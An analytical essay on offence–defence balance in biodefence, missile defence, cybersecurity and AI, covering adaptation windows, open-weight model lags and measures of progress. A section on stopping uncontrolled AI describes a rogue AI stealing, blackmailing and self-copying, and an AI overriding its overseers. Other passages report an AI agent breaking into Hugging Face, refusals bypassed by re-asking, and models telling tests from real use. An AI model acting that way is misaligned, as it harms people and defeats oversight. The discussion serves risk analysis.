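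The 2001 anthrax letters may illustrate the danger from insiders. The FBI blamed an Army vaccine researcher at Fort Detrick, but he died before any trial, and a 2011 National Academies review found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker got his skill and material from defensive research, which the government greatly expanded in response to the attack.

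That expansion may still have been right, but it gave more people access to dangerous pathogens. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 100,000 chance of misusing it in a given year. With 1,000 such people, the chance of at least one misuse is about 1 per cent a year, and with 10,000 it is nearly 10 per cent. If a programme adds 1,000 people and cuts the yearly chance of an equally harmful attack by outsiders from 3 to 2.5 per cent, it makes an attack more likely overall. Nobody knows the rate of misuse, so a sponsor should at least count the people a project would train or give access to.

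The sponsor should also ask whether defenders could get the same benefit without creating the threat. Enemark recommends treatments that work against many pathogens and a system for responding quickly to new ones, neither of which requires making a more dangerous microbe first. Some threat assessment may still be justified when there is evidence of a specific threat. Governments could then publish what kinds of work they do and where, while withholding technical details.

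AI raises the same worry because a model that finds software flaws for programmers to fix can also find them for attackers. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI tools in cyberattacks, and that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testers may miss dangerous abilities. A company that releases a model to help defenders may therefore give attackers abilities it doesn't know about. Early access for defenders, as in Project Glasswing, reduces this danger only if they fix the flaws before attackers exploit them.

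### When a shield looks like preparation for attack

Pathogens and software can leak to anyone, but a defence can also backfire without leaking. In Jervis's security dilemma, one state's arms frighten its neighbours. A shield can have the same effect, even though it can't hurt anybody, because it may also protect its owner from retaliation.

Suppose a country can shoot down 80 nuclear warheads and its rival has 1,000. If the rival attacks first and fires them all, 920 get through and the shield has made almost no difference. If the shield's owner attacks first and destroys 900 of the rival's warheads on the ground, only 100 are left to fire back, and the shield stops all but 20. So the shield helps a country far more if it strikes first than if it waits. The rival may respond by building more missiles or by preparing to launch them at the first sign of attack, which makes an accidental war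 more likely.

In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Kosygin replied that defence was moral and offence immoral. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which banned defences covering either country's whole territory and allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors per site. In 1974 they cut the limit to one site each. With so few interceptors, neither country could have done much to weaken a retaliatory strike by thousands of warheads.

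The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying it needed protection from terrorists and hostile smaller states. Russia said the next day that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented a set of new weapons, including the Sarmat missile, as an answer to American missile defence.

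These events fit the theory, but they don't prove the treaty restrained either side. Both sides kept adding warheads for more than a decade after signing it, and both arsenals shrank after the American withdrawal. Nitze's cost test would not have settled the matter either, because it covers whether a rival can cheaply build more missiles but leaves out the temptation to strike first.

Biodefence can raise the same suspicion. A government that vaccinates its soldiers against anthrax may fear an attack or be planning one. Enemark notes that the American military reportedly became more worried about Iraqi anthrax before the 1991 Gulf War partly because captured Iraqi soldiers had antibodies to it.

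### Counting both directions of attack

The Course Correct shows how to account for a defender's ability to attack when calculating the offence–defence balance. Two rivals have two cost ratios, one for each direction of attack, and multiplying them gives the *compound offence–defence balance*. In its invented example, Countryland must spend 3 to overcome each 1 that Nationplace spends on defence. Nationplace, which has built its forces for attack, needs to spend only 1 to overcome each 6 that Countryland spends on defence.

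| | Before Countryland builds walls | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cost ratio when Countryland attacks | 3 | 3 |
| Cost ratio when Nationplace attacks | 1/6 | 1 |
| Compound balance | 1/2 | 3 |

A product below 1 means that attack is cheaper than defence for both countries. Before the walls are built, Countryland needs to spend 3 units to attack or 6 to defend for each unit Nationplace spends. Nationplace needs to spend a sixth of a unit to attack or a third to defend for each unit Countryland spends. Attacking therefore costs each country half as much as defending. After the walls are built, defending costs each country a third as much as attacking.

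But Countryland has another neighbour, Stateground, which has secretly stockpiled a contagious pathogen. Stateground has never used it, because the disease might spread back to its own people, whom it can't afford to protect. The walls Countryland built against its first enemy also run along Stateground's border, so they would now keep the outbreak inside Countryland, which makes it safer for Stateground to attack.

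The example is contrived. Walls that stop an army would have this effect only if they also stopped most travellers, and The Course Correct acknowledges that the problem may disappear if they don't. It also suggests that Countryland make an ally of Stateground, a remedy that needs no engineering. The mechanism is still worth taking seriously, because anything that protects attackers from their own weapon makes the weapon easier to use.

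The compound balance can also be used to test a shield. Suppose a shield doubles what a rival must spend to attack its owner, but lets the owner attack the rival for a fifth of the previous cost. The product falls by 60 per cent, so the shield has made attack more attractive for both sides. Walls that don't help their owner to attack can only raise the product. The measure ignores how much money each country has and whether either wants a war, so it can show whether a defence pushes two rivals toward or away from attack, but it can't predict what they will do.

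### Whether a halfway improvement can be worse than none

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that a step toward defence doesn't always make states safer. In their model, two equal states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. As offence gains the advantage, welfare first falls and then partly recovers, so a shift toward defence that starts from a large offensive advantage can lower welfare before raising it.

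When defence is very strong, two rival states stay at peace with few arms, which is the best outcome. As attack becomes easier, each needs more arms to deter the other. Arms spending is highest when neither attack nor defence has the advantage, because a slightly larger army then makes the most difference to who wins. Wars are also long and expensive then. When offence is very strong, war is likely, but it is short, and afterwards the winner has no rival to arm against.

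The simplest version of the model gives each state an average payoff of

peace: (1 − a + i/2) / (1 − δ)

war: 1 − a + ½ × (i − c + δ(1 + μ)) / (1 − δ)

Each state has an income of 1 and spends an amount a of it on arms. The benefits in dispute are worth i, the winner gains an extra μ from ruling the loser's territory, and the war costs the winner c. Each period of delay multiplies the value of future income by δ. The ½ is each state's chance of winning before the outcome is known. The table uses invented values, with i and μ both set to 0.5 and δ to 0.9.

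| Situation | Arms (a) | Cost of war (c) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defence, peace | 0.1 | none | 11.5 |
| Neither side favoured, armed peace | 0.3 | none | 9.5 |
| Neither side favoured, long war | 0.3 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Strong offence, short war | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.7 |

On average, the short war comes out slightly ahead of the armed peace, but the winner gets 18.4 while the loser gets only 0.9 because it ceases to exist as a state. Few people would choose that gamble over a peace that gives both sides 9.5.

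Bressler and colleagues find historical support in Japan and China, where long periods of war between small states ended after better weapons and organisation made conquest easier. Qin Shi Huang, China's first emperor, took nine years to conquer the rest of the country. But they advise caution, because leaders often expect a quick victory and get years of slaughter, as Germany's did after invading the Soviet Union in 1941. They also think states do better to unite by agreement than by conquest.

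The recovery at the offensive end depends on one side winning and ending the rivalry. Most of the attacks that defensive programmes are meant to stop wouldn't do this, since a successful pandemic or theft doesn't unite the attacker and the victim under one government. The model therefore gives little reason to leave a hospital or a city undefended, and more reason for caution about a programme that would take two armed rivals from a clear offensive advantage to a rough balance between offence and defence, unless they also agree to limit their arms or defence can realistically be made much stronger.

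### Defences that are hard to sidestep or misuse

A defence is least exposed to these problems if it is broad, passive, shared and useless for attack. A broad defence works against many methods of attack, so an attacker gains little by switching. A passive defence works without anyone having to create a threat or strike an enemy. A defence shared with neighbours and rivals doesn't push attacks onto them or give its owner an advantage in a war. If a defence is useless for attack, attackers gain nothing by stealing it.

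| Defence | Broad | Passive | Easy to share | Useless for attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner indoor air | Yes, if the pathogen is airborne | Yes | Yes | Nearly |
| Vaccine for one pathogen | No | Yes | Yes | No, if only the attacker has it |
| Software proved free of memory errors | Against one large class of flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that finds software flaws | Yes | No | With trusted users | No |
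| National missile shield | Only against missiles | No | Rarely | No, if it covers a first strike |
| Making new pathogens to study them | Rarely | No | No | No |

A defence with a low score can still deserve funding. AI that finds flaws is useful to attackers, but they will probably have it anyway, and refusing to use it would leave the flaws in place. A vaccine for one pathogen may be worth buying if that pathogen is much deadlier than anything else an attacker could make. Broad defences can also be weaker against a particular threat than a countermeasure designed for it.

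Sharing is the easiest feature for governments to add after they have bought the defence. A country that stocks masks only for its own people would be partly protected if it released a pathogen, and its neighbours can't be sure that it won't. If it helps them stock the same masks, such an attack would achieve less, and they have less reason to fear the stockpile.

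## Getting defences in place in time

A defence can be broad, shared and useless for attack, and still arrive too late. Most defences go through several steps, and better technology speeds up some steps far more than others. Testing the Covid vaccines and building up production, for example, took far longer than designing them.

Suppose a defence takes 18 months: 4 to design, 5 to test, 2 to get approval, 4 to manufacture and 3 to install. If AI makes design four times as fast, the defence still takes 15 months. An attacker whose work is nearly all design, such as someone writing malicious software, may be able to work almost four times as fast. The defender then falls further behind, even if the finished defence would stop the attack every time.

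Short delays also help attackers. Firefox's developers publish some security fixes in the browser's open code before users receive the update. In an October 2026 test described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Shipping the update sooner after publishing the fix would leave attackers less time to do this.

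### The adaptation window

The *adaptation window* is the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability to attackers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call it the "critical period" and explain why it exists. Better chips and algorithms keep reducing the cost of training a model to a given standard. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. People with small budgets can therefore afford capabilities that only the biggest spenders once had. The biggest spenders also get more for their money, so they usually reach the next capability first.

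If the cost of an ability falls by a factor of g each year, and a follower can spend only 1/R of what the leader spends, the follower reaches it after

ln R / ln g years

For the image classifier, g was about 3.8. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would be 21 months behind.

The real window is much shorter, because most attackers don't need to train anything. Some companies with large budgets publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and then anyone can download and run them. Thieves might also steal the weights of a closed model.

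*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest estimate of the lag. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score on a general index that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* both test hacking skills.

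| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |

Raschka's figure of 93 days was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. So for abilities at that level, the window lasted only 64 days from public release. Developers have their models before release, so the full window is longer, but only people with inside access can use the extra time.

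AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the window has narrowed on its tests. Once it closes, attackers face few obstacles. The open model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. None of these tests covers biology, where the window may be longer because an attacker also needs laboratory skills.

### Eighteen months against eight

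Suppose the window is 8 months, which is longer than any lag in the table. If work on the 18-month defence starts the day the ability appears, attackers have the ability from month 8 and the defence is ready in month 18, so people are exposed for 10 months. The last column assumes a 5 per cent chance of a serious attack in each exposed month.

| Change | Defence ready | Attackers get the ability | Months exposed | Chance of a serious attack |
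|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 18 | Month 8 | 10 | 40% |
| Defence 6 months faster | Month 12 | Month 8 | 4 | 19% |
| Window 6 months longer | Month 18 | Month 14 | 4 | 19% |
| Both | Month 12 | Month 14 | 0 | 0% |

In this example, speeding up the defence by six months does as much good as delaying attackers' access by six months. The choice therefore depends on what must be given up to gain each month and what other effects follow. Speeding up one defence helps against one threat, while a delay gives every defence under way more time, but usually by keeping a useful product from people who would have used it well. A defender who installs protection in the most exposed places first gets much of the benefit before month 18, although the table treats protection as arriving all at once.

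### Ways to gain time

In the example, defenders hear about the ability immediately. If a company instead tests a model privately for three months and defenders learn of it only on release day, they start three months late and are exposed for 13 months. Early access, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, removes that delay but doesn't lengthen the window.

Early access works best where a few organisations can protect many others, as the makers of browsers and operating systems can. It helps a vaccine factory less, and each organisation with access is another possible source of leaks. Early access also depends on the company knowing what its model can do. Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous abilities may become apparent only after release, so early access needs thorough testing too.

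Companies can lengthen the window by delaying a release, limiting it to vetted customers, or offering the model as a service that they monitor. But the window closes as soon as any capable developer publishes comparable weights, which nobody can take back. On Raschka's figures, the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December. If every Chinese developer had kept its weights private, and nobody else had beaten Amazon, the lag would have been 177 days instead of 93, a gain of 12 weeks.

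Restriction also takes tools away from defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agent broke into its systems. In the same article, a critic of open release replies that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew does. Both points are probably right, because open models help defenders who can put them to use quickly, and Hugging Face is much quicker than most.

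Stockpiling saves the most time because only delivery remains. But the defender has to buy before knowing what the threat will be, so stockpiling suits masks better than vaccines. Even an unproven vaccine can still be worth storing if researchers have agreed in advance how to test it. In September 2022, Uganda declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola with no approved vaccine. Doses of an experimental vaccine arrived 79 days later, when the outbreak was almost over and there were too few cases for a trial. When the virus returned in January 2025, the country already had doses and researchers had a trial plan ready. They began vaccinating four days after the government declared the outbreak.

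Advance purchase agreements let manufacturers start production before testing ends. In July 2020 the American government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of Pfizer's Covid vaccine if regulators authorised it, so Pfizer could produce doses during the trials knowing it had a buyer. The company bears the loss under such a contract if the product fails, so smaller firms may need the government to pay for production whatever the result.

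In the 18-month example, manufacturing during testing saves 4 months and cuts the exposure from 10 months to 6. If the government pays $200 million for production and the defence has an even chance of failing its tests, the government wastes $100 million on average. If the defence works, the chance of a serious attack falls from 40 to 26 per cent. Paying early is worthwhile if such an attack would do more than about $1.5 billion of harm.

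If a pre-agreed trial plan saves another 3 months of testing and approval, the defence is ready in month 11. Delaying the release of the weights by 3 months would then close the rest of the 10-month gap.

### Who pays for a shared defence

Most of these measures also protect people who pay nothing for them. Suppose a defence costs $400 million and would save each of ten countries $100 million. Together they would gain $600 million by building it, but any country that paid alone would lose $300 million. If they split the cost, each pays $40 million and comes out $60 million ahead. But each would do better by letting the other nine pay, so the defence may never get built.

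One remedy is a pledge that takes effect only if enough others make it too. Another is to rely on a country large enough that its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. Relying on one country can work for a vaccine, which needs to be developed only once. It works less well for disease monitoring, which every country has to run, so rich countries may need to pay for it in poor ones.

AI developers could also pay, since their products help create the need for defences. Pilz and colleagues doubt that developers will always build defences unprompted, and suggest that governments may have to hire them. A levy of 0.4 per cent on OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, at its August 2026 rate, would cover the $400 million defence. In *d/acc*, Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to do catastrophic harm. This would give owners a reason to improve their security,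 but it could ruin a small hospital that can't afford better security.

Delaying a release also hurts the developer and its customers. If a model would earn $500 million a month, a three-month delay costs up to $1.5 billion in sales. Spending a few hundred million dollars on faster testing and manufacture may be a cheaper way to gain the same three months.

### Fifty years or five

AI safety critics told Buterin that defensive acceleration suits a 50-year horizon, not a 5-year one. They have a point about the slowest defences, since improving the air in most of a country's buildings, or replacing its old software, could take decades.

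In his 80,000 Hours interview in 2024, Buterin said that disaster within five years seemed less likely than it had a year earlier, because AI progress had felt more incremental. More recent evidence suggests that progress is accelerating. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI's help with the research.

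The figure is uncertain. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Work without clear right answers may be speeding up less.

Even so, the range matters a great deal for planning. Suppose that at the old pace a dangerous ability would first appear in 24 months and reach attackers 8 months later. Suppose also that a defender starts work today on a defence that takes 18 months to put in place. If leaders and followers speed up equally, the dates change as follows.

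| Pace compared with before | Ability appears | Attackers get it | When the defence is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | Month 24 | Month 32 | 14 months early |
| 1.4 times | Month 17 | Month 23 | 5 months early |
| Twice | Month 12 | Month 16 | 2 months late |
| 2.9 times | Month 8 | Month 11 | 7 months late |

If only the leader doubles its pace, attackers still don't get the ability until month 32, and the window grows from 8 months to 20. METR's finding concerns one leading company, so it doesn't settle whether others will speed up too. But a defender who waits for the ability to appear before starting would be relying on the others not speeding up.

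In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. RSI means AI systems building better AI systems without needing people. Mowshowitz allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. If the extrapolation holds, even five years would overestimate the time available to put defences in place.

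Buterin answers the short-horizon objection by proposing to buy time as well as build defences, if necessary through the emergency cut in the world's computing power. *d/acc* suggests putting a chip in each large AI machine that lets it run only if it receives weekly signatures from three international bodies. The same signatures would serve every machine, so the bodies could not stop a rival's machines without stopping all the others. Buterin thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve more than many years of complacency.

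In the 18-month example, a one-year pause starting during the window would lengthen the window from 8 months to 20, which is enough. The pause would help most with defences that depend on factories and installers. It would help less with those that depend on AI, such as searching software for flaws, because defenders would also lose most of their computing power. The pause would also need preparation, because machines already in use lack the special chip and governments would have to agree on who signs.

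The objection is therefore a good reason to rank defences by how long they take to put in place. Stockpiling respirators for essential workers and making DNA screening compulsory could both happen within five years. A programme that protects nobody until its twentieth year relies on AI progressing much more slowly than it has lately.

### Using AI to stop uncontrolled AI

In the case that most worries these critics, the attacker is an AI system that nobody controls. The natural hope is that well-behaved AI systems, built earlier and in greater numbers, would stop it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2022 essay, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, that they might fail. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.)

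Byrnes argues partly from the familiar point that destroying things is easier than protecting them, and partly from what each side is willing to do. An uncontrolled AI can steal money, blackmail people and copy itself onto hacked computers. A well-behaved AI does only what the people in charge of it will authorise, and they accept legal and moral limits. Suppose it tells them that the only reliable protection is to break into thousands of strangers' computers and delete the rogue copies, or to seize the world's AI chips so that nobody can build another such system. Most companies and many governments would refuse, and an AI that went ahead anyway would no longer be well behaved.

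These limits matter most at the beginning, when stopping the uncontrolled AI would be easiest. A security company needs an owner's permission to clean a computer. The police can sometimes act without it, but generally only in their own country and when they suspect a crime. An AI that spent its first months renting servers and earning money lawfully would give neither grounds to act.

The contest function gives a rough idea of how much the legal limits on defenders might help an uncontrolled AI. Suppose the AI has 1 unit of resources and a fourfold advantage, and the defenders have 100 units. If the defenders can use everything, the AI's chance of success is about 4 per cent. It rises to about 17 per cent if the law lets them use only a fifth of their resources, and to about 44 per cent if they can use only a twentieth.

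Under the same formula, a large enough lead in resources makes up for a good deal of restraint, which is why others are more hopeful. Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders to keep having the most capable models and to be able to run many more copies of them. Law-abiding defenders can also buy computing power openly, get owners' permission to access their systems, and work with the police, while a fugitive AI has to hide. Buterin pointed out in the 80,000 Hours interview that even a slight lead would grow if AI improved faster than exponentially.

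The size of the current head start depends on the measure. Mozilla's estimate implies that the best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can. Mozilla also estimates that the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, the lead would disappear in about 11 months, though the speed-up at Anthropic may already have changed the closed trend.

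A head start doesn't help if the uncontrolled AI comes from the leading developer. The agent that broke into Hugging Face was OpenAI's, and the defenders got help from an open model some months behind the best. This is weak evidence about a determined opponent, because it was one incident and the agent was not trying to take over anything. Pilz and colleagues add that if the most capable models are hard to control, developers can't safely use them for defence. A developer that slows down to make its models safe may also lose some of its lead.

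Governments can relax some of the legal limits. In early 2021, hackers planted hidden entry points on thousands of email servers running Microsoft Exchange. Six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws the hackers had used, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed entry points from hundreds of American servers, with a court's permission but without asking the owners first. That is far too slow against an AI that can copy itself in minutes. Legislators could decide beforehand who may order such an operation and on what evidence, which would require little money and no factories. But a standing power to enter anyone's computer is the sort of central control that Buterin wants to avoid. It would be harder to abuse a power that covered only one named program and lapsed after a few days unless a court renewed it.

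## Telling whether the balance has moved

A defence can be ready in time and still make no difference, so whoever paid for it needs a way to find out. The number of attacks is the obvious measure, but it depends on much more than how easy attacking is. Roughly,

recorded attacks = targets × attempts per target × success rate × share noticed

Only the success rate is a useful measure of the balance, and only if attackers put the same effort into each attempt. The number of attempts changes with motive and deterrence. In this invented example, it more than doubles even though defence improves.

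| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations online | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Attempts on each per year | 10 | 10 |
| Success rate | 5% | 4% |
| Successful attacks | 500 | 600 |
| Share noticed | 30% | 60% |
| Recorded attacks | 150 | 360 |

Something like this has happened with zero days. In *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, Healey and Jain (2025) note that Google saw attackers use 97 in 2023, over 50 per cent more than in 2022, and ask whether that means defenders were doing better or worse. After an earlier jump, Schneier's *The Proliferation of Zero-days* quoted reporters whose sources all thought defenders were catching more of these attacks, not that the true number had doubled.

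Lists of incidents are even less reliable. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) warns of a historic change in cybersecurity and cites a few weeks of bad news as evidence. Its list includes a $6.34 billion loss at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but also a halt to American flights caused by a router upgrade.

A low number of attacks can also be a bad sign, because attackers may be so strong that victims give in to threats before any attack takes place.

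### Tabarrok's case for a stable balance

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technology, argues that the balance rarely changes much even when technology does. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither died out nor come to threaten a large share of the internet's economic value. Deaths in war per head of population varied a lot between 1400 and 2013 but show almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes. Reading DNA has become much cheaper with no visible rise in biological attacks. Tabarrok concludes that the burden of proof is on people who expect AI to be different.

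One of Tabarrok's two explanations is that attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold what it conquers, and hackers must protect their own computers, so a technology that makes attacking or defending easier may not favour either side overall. This applies to states and criminal gangs, but not to a lone attacker with a pathogen and nothing to protect.

The other is that defenders adjust their effort, because a weapon that threatens greater losses justifies spending more to stop it. Accurate long-range rifles made it easier to shoot a president, so bodyguards put presidents behind bulletproof glass and in armoured cars. If $10,000 of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would buy any protection that cost less than losing the carrier.

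That is often true, but it undermines the evidence. Suppose attackers with $10,000 of drones force the navy to spend $2 billion on protection. No carrier sinks and nobody dies, but the balance has moved a long way. By Tabarrok's own account, defenders keep deaths and losses steady by responding when the balance moves, so steady deaths and losses can't show that the balance stayed where it was.

Critics also argue that the balance has shifted in ways that a graph of war deaths may not show. Castles favoured defence until cannon could break them, and machine guns and barbed wire favoured it again in the First World War until tanks helped the attacker. These changes affected who could conquer whom. Critics add that death rates in war also depend on politics, alliances and medicine, which makes them a poor measure of the balance.

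Defenders also need time to adjust, so they may keep up with a slow change but lose to a fast one. Similarly, foxes and rabbits can coexist for centuries in open country, where the rabbits have places to hide, but in a small sealed habitat one species often wipes out another.

Finally, the historical record can't include a catastrophe that left nobody to record it, and it is weak evidence of how likely rare catastrophes are. If the chance of a deliberate pandemic were 6 per cent a year, we would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none in 50 years. The record also comes from before AI could help someone cause a pandemic.

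### Whether defence kept the balance stable

If outcomes have been stable, defensive spending may be the reason. Tabarrok estimates that the American military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4 per cent a year from 1980 to 2020, or nearly fivefold in total. In the earlier contest function, an attacker with 1 unit and a fourfold advantage has a 25 per cent chance of success against 12 units of defence. That chance stays at 25 per cent if both budgets grow fivefold, but rises to 63 per cent if only the attacker's does. In the first case, a graph of successful attacks would be flat, and someone could wrongly conclude that the extra defence had achieved nothing.

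The alternative explanation is that attackers never became much more dangerous. One way to test this is to compare defenders who spent heavily with those who didn't. Healey and Jain report findings from Cyentia, a research firm, that the largest companies have become a third less likely to suffer an incident since 2008, while small businesses have become twice as likely. We would expect this if spending worked, but it isn't proof, because small firms also moved much more of their business online in those years.

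Stability is therefore a poor argument against defensive spending in general, but it affects who should pay. A company that would bear the whole loss from an attack will probably adjust without a grant. So a funder's money matters more where the harm would fall on others, or where the first attack could be so catastrophic that nobody would have a chance to adjust.

Tabarrok's view may soon be tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Hackening*, reports that many people at a small conference in October 2026 expected AI to make the internet severely hostile within 6 to 12 months. If that happens by October 2027, the burden of proof will have shifted. The prediction would be more useful if it included a threshold, such as losses above a certain share of online sales.

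### Signs from cyberdefence

Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher, has tried to find better measures than a count of attacks. CSIAC's *Is Defense Winning* (2025), a presentation for a US Defense Department information centre, describes a scale. At the defenders' end, attackers struggle to achieve even simple goals against poorly funded organisations. At the attackers' end, even advanced defenders struggle to stop basic attacks. Before about 1970, when computers sat in locked rooms, the world was near the defenders' end.

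Healey and Jain sort the evidence into threat, vulnerability and consequence, and ask what defenders would expect to see in each if they were winning. In *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, Schneier quotes Healey's view that trends matter more than exact figures. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the newest figures on detection and exploitation, which come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

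| Indicator | Earlier | Latest | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time an intruder goes undetected | Over 400 days (2011), 11 days (2024) | 14 days (2025) | Defence since 2011, offence slightly in the last year |
| Intrusions that the victim detects first | 43% (2024) | 52% (2025) | Defence |
| Average time from disclosure of a flaw to its use in attacks | 63 days (2018), 5 days (2023) | −7 days (2025) | Probably offence |
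| Highest price that the broker Crowdfense advertised for a phone exploit | $3 million (2019) | $9 million (2024) | Defence, weakly |
| Median loss relative to a firm's revenue | 2008 level | Nearly 8 times higher (2025) | Offence |

The recent rise in detection time probably reflects a change in the mix of intrusions rather than weaker defence. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes the rise largely to more cases of espionage and of North Koreans who take remote IT jobs. The median in both categories was 122 days, so more such cases would raise the overall figure even if defenders found every kind of intruder as fast as before. The figure also covers only intruders whom somebody eventually found, so defenders who start finding spies they used to miss will appear to have become slower.

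The time to exploitation is harder to interpret. In 2025 Healey and Jain took its fall from 63 days to 5 as a good sign, because faster patching by companies may have forced attackers to hurry. The latest figure is below zero because attackers often use a flaw before a patch exists. That might mean patching has forced them to rely on zero days, or that zero days have become easier to find.

A better measure is how long machines stay open to attack, which is the time defenders take to fix a flaw minus the time attackers take to exploit it. Healey and Jain cite figures from Cobalt, a security-testing company, showing that the median time to fix serious flaws fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 days. Subtracting the exploitation times gives about 49 days of exposure at the start and 32 by 2023. At an exploitation time of −7 days, exposure rises back to 44 days if fixing has not sped up. These estimates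 are rough because the two sets of figures cover different flaws and different companies.

Healey has since become gloomier about the near future. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) uses a different measure, the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and the first confirmed attack. That time fell from ten months to three hours in five years, while organisations take 243 days on average to patch. Healey thinks AI may eventually protect most systems, but expects "years of hell" first.

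Exploit prices should rise as software gets harder to break. The broker Crowdfense tripled its top offer between 2019 and 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. Vlcek argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that top prices remain at $7 million to $9 million because AI makes common flaws cheap to find, but not the rare ones that only one party knows about. Vlcek's company sells a tool for finding rare flaws, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

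However, brokers may pay much less than they advertise. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which AI agents helped to compile, contrasts the $20 million that a Russian broker once advertised with the $1.3 million it paid for eight exploits stolen from an American contractor. Stolen goods sell cheaply and these exploits may have been less valuable, so the gap is probably larger than usual. Prices also rise when more governments want to buy.

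AI makes exploit prices even harder to interpret because it shortens an exploit's useful life. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) calls an unknown flaw a "half-day" if AI models search the software so heavily that somebody else will probably find the flaw soon. Suppose an exploit used to cost $1 million and work for a year, which is about $83,000 a month. If the price falls to $300,000 but the exploit works for only a month, the attacker pays more than three times as much for each month of access. The lower price would make it look as if offence had gained when the change had favoured defence.

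Losses need to be adjusted for how much people do online. If losses triple while online business quadruples, losses per dollar of business have fallen by a quarter. Cyentia's figures have risen sharply even when adjusted for each firm's revenue. But ransomware gangs' income fell by 35 per cent in 2024, even though the number of victims was at or near a record, because fewer victims paid. Healey and Jain found no solid figures on deaths.

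Software and detection therefore seem to have improved for years without reducing the harm. Perhaps attacks do more damage now because businesses depend more on computers. The record number of patches in 2026 could mean that software became safer or only that more flaws were found.

The most direct way to measure the balance is to pay people to attack. The cost ratio depends on A(D), the least an attacker must spend to succeed, which hired testers can estimate by recording the hours and money they need to break in. They should use the latest tools each time, because attackers will. *The falling cost of a hack*, by the security company Xint, describes a test in which AI models looked for one critical flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. No model could find it in May 2026, but one found it for $43 in July and another run cost $4 in September. Finding a flaw is only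 part of an attack, and this was only one flaw, but a test of defences done in May would have been out of date by September.

### Substitutes for attacks in biology

Deliberate biological attacks are too rare to count, so a funder has to measure the steps that a defence would need to complete.

Exercises can show whether the balance has moved if they make people carry out the work instead of describing their plans. In 2016, a British exercise, Cygnus, simulated an influenza pandemic and found that the country was not ready for a severe one. In 2019, the Global Health Security Index, which scored countries mostly on published information about their capacities, ranked the United States first and Britain second. Both later lost more people to Covid, relative to population, than many countries ranked below them. One exercise and one index can't prove a general rule, but they suggest that a good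 score on paper is weak evidence of readiness.

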